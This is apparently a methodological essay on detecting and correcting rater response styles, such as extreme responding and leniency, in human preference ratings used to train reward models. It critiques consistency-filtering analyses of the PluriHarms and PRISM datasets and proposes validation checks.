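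Acquiescence of the same strength can raise or lower the correlation between two scores, depending on how it correlates with the attitudes they measure. Suppose two attitudes are uncorrelated, each has a standard deviation of one point, and each standard deviation of acquiescence adds 0.3 points to both scores. The scores then have a correlation of 0.08 if acquiescence is uncorrelated with both attitudes, 0.25 if its correlation with each is 0.4, and −0.18 if its correlation with each is −0.4. An extreme style distorts averages less than acquiescence does because it pushes high answers up and low answers down, and these shifts largely cancel when answers fall evenly on both sides of the middle.

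Ignoring response style can distort individual scores even when the average bias is small. Huang assumed that extreme style and trait were unrelated, and still found that ignoring the style substantially changed the rank order of people's trait estimates. A developer who only wants the average preference of a large group can therefore worry less about style than one who personalises a system to each rater.

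The correlation between leniency and position, which determines how much a style matters, is also hard to estimate. As explained earlier, a shift in the leanings exactly cancels the addition of h u_i to every rater's leniency in the factor model. Suppose leniency and position are unrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1. With h = 1, their correlation becomes 0.71, and with h = −1 it becomes −0.71. In general it is h/√(1 + h²), which can take any value between −1 and 1. Ratings alone are therefore compatible with one camp being much more lenient, with the other camp being much more lenient, and with no difference between them. An estimated correlation near zero may only reflect the model's penalty or prior. Neutral responses can distinguish these cases.

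The choice of model affects the estimate for extreme style. In *How Extreme Is It Anyways*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to 1,457 datasets from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-old students. Each dataset held one country's answers to one questionnaire scale in one year. The average correlation between extreme style and trait was about zero in the response trees and negative in the nominal models. They attribute most of this difference to selection, because they reported each model's estimates mainly for the datasets it fitted best, and nominal models tended to fit best where the correlation was negative.

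### Predicting judgments on another topic

Developers often test a model on judgments they held back at random. This test can't distinguish a response style from strong opinions unless the held-back judgments come from an unrelated topic. The same limit applies to counting scores at the ends of the scale.

Suppose a rater gives 70 percent of responses about cooking an end score, meaning the highest or lowest score on the scale, while other raters average 35 percent on both cooking and politics. A model with a style term estimated from the rater's cooking scores predicts 28 end scores in 40 political judgments, while a model without the term predicts 14. If the rater gives 28, the term makes the observed pattern of scores, each counted as end or not, about 25,000 times more probable. If the rater gives 14, the term makes the pattern about 33,000 times less probable, so it reflected strong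 feelings about food and shouldn't be used to correct political judgments.

After the correction, a rater's position should still predict which side they take on related political questions that weren't in the training data. If those predictions get worse, the correction has probably removed some of the disagreement.

A developer with ratings on only one topic can measure style separately. In *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces*, participants rated their agreement with 16 unrelated statements, such as "I am a homebody", on a six-point scale. Each participant's share of 1s and 6s measured their extreme style. Such a list takes a few minutes to complete, but with only 16 answers, an estimate of a true share of 35 percent has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The list is therefore better suited to checking a correction across many raters than to correcting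 one person's scores.

### Stability over time and format

A style estimate that changes from week to week can't reflect a lasting habit, so the developer should estimate style again after an interval. Noise makes even a stable habit look unstable, but dividing the correlation between sessions by the correlation within a session allows for this. Suppose style estimates from two halves of the same session have a correlation of 0.6, and estimates from two different sessions, each based on as much data as one of those halves, have a correlation of 0.5. The adjusted correlation is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If the correlation between sessions were only 0.1, the style estimate would fail the check, and a correction based on the first session would add errors to the second.

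The developer can also change the rating form, such as from five categories to seven or from numbers to words. If the estimate is stable over time but not across forms, the rater's habit is specific to one form. The correction may still be valid for data collected on that form, but the developer shouldn't apply it elsewhere or describe it as a trait of the rater. Switching to direct comparisons can't show whether leniency was real, because leniency cancels in them.

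Stability across subjects is better evidence of response style than stability over time, because an opinion about one subject has no obvious reason to reappear in answers about another. Merhof and colleagues cite studies in which people's style estimates were stable across psychological constructs.

### Real intensity or habit

A person who uses the ends of the scale on every topic could still be reporting strong feelings. The best evidence that extreme answers can carry information comes from tests with right answers. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* covers 11 tests in which people rated possible answers to questions about emotions. The share of extreme ratings was highly correlated with ability, because people with more ability more readily gave the lowest scores to clearly wrong answers and the highest to clearly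 right ones. Subtracting an "extreme style" from these ratings would remove part of the ability the tests measure. Similarly, if a doctor gives a 1 to medical advice containing a dangerous error and less knowledgeable raters give it a 3, the correction could remove some of the doctor's expertise.

On attitude questionnaires, extreme answers look more like a habit. *Different Styles, Different Times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) reviews studies linking extreme responding to intolerance of ambiguity, simplistic thinking and decisiveness, and reports that education and intelligence seem to reduce it. This is nearly the reverse of the result for emotional intelligence. Merhof and colleagues report that people answered faster when their answer matched their usual style, as one would expect if the style is a shortcut that saves thought. But firm opinions may also come to mind quickly, so speed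 alone doesn't show whether an answer reflects style or opinion.

Model fit also can't show whether a correction removed style or disagreement. Schoenmakers and colleagues found that a model with an extreme response style fitted better than one without it in all 1,457 PISA datasets. That is strong evidence that students differ in how readily they use end categories. But each model was fitted to answers from a single scale, so the extra dimension could represent how strongly students felt about a topic such as mathematics. The researchers also mention that other kinds of misfit could have favoured the style models.

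A better test is whether the rater uses end scores selectively. A rater who uses them because they see quality clearly should give them to obviously good and bad responses and give middling scores to borderline ones, while a rater who uses them out of habit should give them to borderline responses too. If a rater gives end scores to 80 percent of clear cases and 15 percent of borderline ones, correcting for extreme style would do harm. If the figures are 80 and 70 percent, the correction is easier to justify. The developer needs someone other than the rater to decide which responses are borderline, and on questions of value that person's judgment may favour one side.

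Both accounts are probably right for some raters. For preference data, the sensible default is to correct only the part of a rater's extremity that also appears on unrelated topics and borderline responses, and to leave the rest in the rater's estimated position. This will leave some response style in the data, but developers can remove it later, while they can't recover an opinion from corrected scores if the originals are gone.

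### Comparing positions with an outside criterion

An outside criterion is information about a rater's preferences that doesn't come from the same ratings. If the model places people by how much detail they want, the developer could check whether those at the high end more often ask the assistant to expand its answers. If the correlation between people's positions and these requests rises from 0.40 to 0.45 after the correction, that suggests the correction removed noise or style. If the correlation falls to 0.25, that suggests the correction removed real preferences.

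This reasoning fails if the same response styles affect the criterion. A second questionnaire on the same five-point scale would be a poor choice because a shared style can inflate the correlation before the correction, in which case the correlation should fall afterwards. Records of behaviour avoid this problem but have their own biases, since some people rarely ask an assistant for anything twice.

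Style estimates also need a criterion, and personality traits are a poor one. Henninger and Plieninger report that some studies found positive relations between response styles and the Big Five personality traits, some found negative relations, and some found none. With results this mixed, almost any estimate would agree with some earlier study.

### Changing the anchor or the penalty

The last check is to refit the model with another defensible anchor, constraint or penalty. The estimates will change somewhat, and the developer needs to know whether the conclusion changes too. In Community Notes, for example, the penalties affect how much of a lenient rater's extra approval the model attributes to position. If one camp looks lenient under one penalty and severe under another, the data don't support either description.

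Oldenburg's analysis of a real questionnaire shows how large these changes can be. Among 1,317 people, the correlation between fear and anxiety was 0.46 with plain total scores and 0.60 in a standard latent-variable model. Two versions of the style correction, which differed only in how they weighted the errors, gave 0.39 and 0.30. The correction requires the analyst to limit how much people's personal multipliers can vary. A narrower limit reduces overcorrection, but Oldenburg found no obvious way to choose it.

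Oldenburg recommends comparing corrected and uncorrected estimates and, if they differ, preferably relying on the corrected ones. Comparing them is good advice, but preferring the corrected estimates is harder to defend, because the same method tended to overcorrect in the simulations. Reporting the range from 0.30 to 0.60 would be more honest, since all four estimates support a positive link between fear and anxiety but none shows precisely how strong it is.

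### Consistent raters in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues propose filtering or weighting raters by their consistency. Besides the 13-point gap in harm scores between the less and the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters, they found a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average score. They conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency is not symmetric noise.

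One objection is that a rater who scores everything near 100 is severe and has little room to be inconsistent. Suppose an ordinary rater gives two prompts on a serious theme 80 and 100, and two on a mild theme 20 and 40. A severe rater with the same views adds 40 points to each score, up to the maximum of 100, and so gives 100 and 100 on the serious theme and 60 and 80 on the mild one. If a gap of 15 points or more within a theme counts as inconsistent, the ordinary rater is inconsistent on both themes and the severe rater only on the mild one.

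That objection applies to the researchers' counts of inconsistent pairs, but not directly to the 13-point gap. For the gap, they divided the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected from grouping that rater's scores at random. Adding a constant to all the scores or doubling them leaves this ratio unchanged. Only the limits of the scale can distort it, in either direction. In the example, the average ratio is 0.15 for the ordinary rater, 0.11 for the rater who adds 20 points and 0.27 for the one who adds 40. Scale use could therefore contribute to the gap, but a simple ceiling effect doesn't explain it.

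A more serious problem is that the ratio measures how similarly people score different prompts on the same theme, not whether they repeat their judgments. Those prompts can differ in how harmful they are. The table shows two hypothetical raters who would both give the same answers if asked again.

| Prompt | Rater who judges each request | Rater who judges by theme |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: asks for a method | 90 | 90 |
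| Self-harm: asks how to help a friend | 10 | 90 |
| Cooking: asks for a soup recipe | 10 | 10 |
| Cooking: asks how to store rice | 10 | 10 |
| Average score | 30 | 50 |
| Average inconsistency ratio | 1 | 0 |

The first rater distinguishes a dangerous request from a caring one and gets a ratio of 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weakly structured or absent preferences. The second rater treats every mention of self-harm as dangerous and looks perfectly consistent. This rater also gives higher harm scores, so differences in how finely people distinguish between requests could produce the negative correlation even if the ratings contained no noise. Hidden repeats of identical prompts would test this explanation, but PluriHarms has none.

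#### The flipped labels

The published figure of 18.6 percent for flipped majority labels seems to add up two separate counts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts changed label when the draws included only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they included only the less consistent half. Together, that is 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent. If the published figure is this sum, filtering out the less consistent raters flips only about 11 percent of labels.

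Similarly, the two halves differ by 13 points, but dropping one of them raises the overall average by only 6.6 points, about half as much.

Some labels would flip under any filter. For example, if 53 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, the majority would reverse in roughly a quarter of random halves of the pool. Comparing the filter with random halves would show how many of the 17 flips are due to consistency. Most of the remaining flips could still follow from the difference in severity, so they aren't separate evidence that the filtered labels are better.

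#### The robustness checks

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often raters gave conflicting scores to similar prompts, using different definitions of "similar" and "conflicting". The rate changed little when they varied how similar two prompts had to be. They also replaced the fixed 15-point cutoff for conflicting scores with one based on the standard deviation of each rater's score differences.

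| Cutoff for a conflict | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 54.0% | 37.3% |
| 1 personal SD | 46.4% | 31.0% |
| 1.5 personal SDs | 32.2% | 21.6% |
| 2 personal SDs | 21.2% | 14.7% |

The personal cutoff was meant to allow for differences in scale use, but it also rises as a rater becomes less consistent. If a rater's differences follow a normal curve around zero, 32 percent of them exceed one standard deviation whether the typical difference is 2 points or 20. The rates in the lower rows are therefore a poor measure of how consistent anyone is. A cutoff based on the spread of a rater's scores across all prompts would adjust for scale use without this problem. The researchers also used the personal cutoffs only to test how common conflicts are, not to recheck the 13-point gap or the flipped labels.

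The conflict rates for PRISM have another weakness. PRISM participants wrote prompts and scored replies from several models, so two scores for the same prompt often refer to different replies. The main analysis found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent), while the robustness check found them in 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cutoff. The larger set probably consists mostly of different replies to one prompt, which raters are supposed to score differently. This may also explain why the median PRISM rater conflicted on over half of similar pairs.

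Of the 136 conflicts, only 65 involved identical replies, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. Those 44 are good evidence that some people's scores are unstable. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so they can't show how often people give the same reply the same score.

The wording test in PluriHarms is more convincing. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked in different words how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored the two versions 100 and 0. However, the whole pool scored the first version about 15 points higher on average, so raters may have seen a real difference between them. In each of the other two pairs, the two versions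 had almost identical average scores. Even so, 22.2 percent of raters scored the two prompts about finding security flaws in an app more than 30 points apart, which looks more like inconsistency in individual raters.

### Effects on trained reward models

Little is known about whether any of this improves a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train one to test their filter. The closest evidence comes from pairwise comparisons, where Kaufmann and colleagues ranked the preference strengths stated by each annotator separately. This brought only a small gain that could be due to chance.

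A direct test would train the same reward model on raw labels, on corrected labels, and on labels altered at random to the same extent. If the correction filters out inconsistent raters, the random version would drop the same number of raters at random. The test judgments should come from new raters and stay uncorrected, because correcting both the training and test data could raise accuracy just by making the test easier.

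The developer should also report accuracy separately for each camp. Suppose the majority camp contains 80 percent of people, and the model initially predicts choices in both camps with 70 percent accuracy. If the correction raises accuracy to 74 percent for the majority and lowers it to 62 percent for the minority, overall accuracy rises to 71.6 percent, so the correction would look like a success if the developer reported only that figure.
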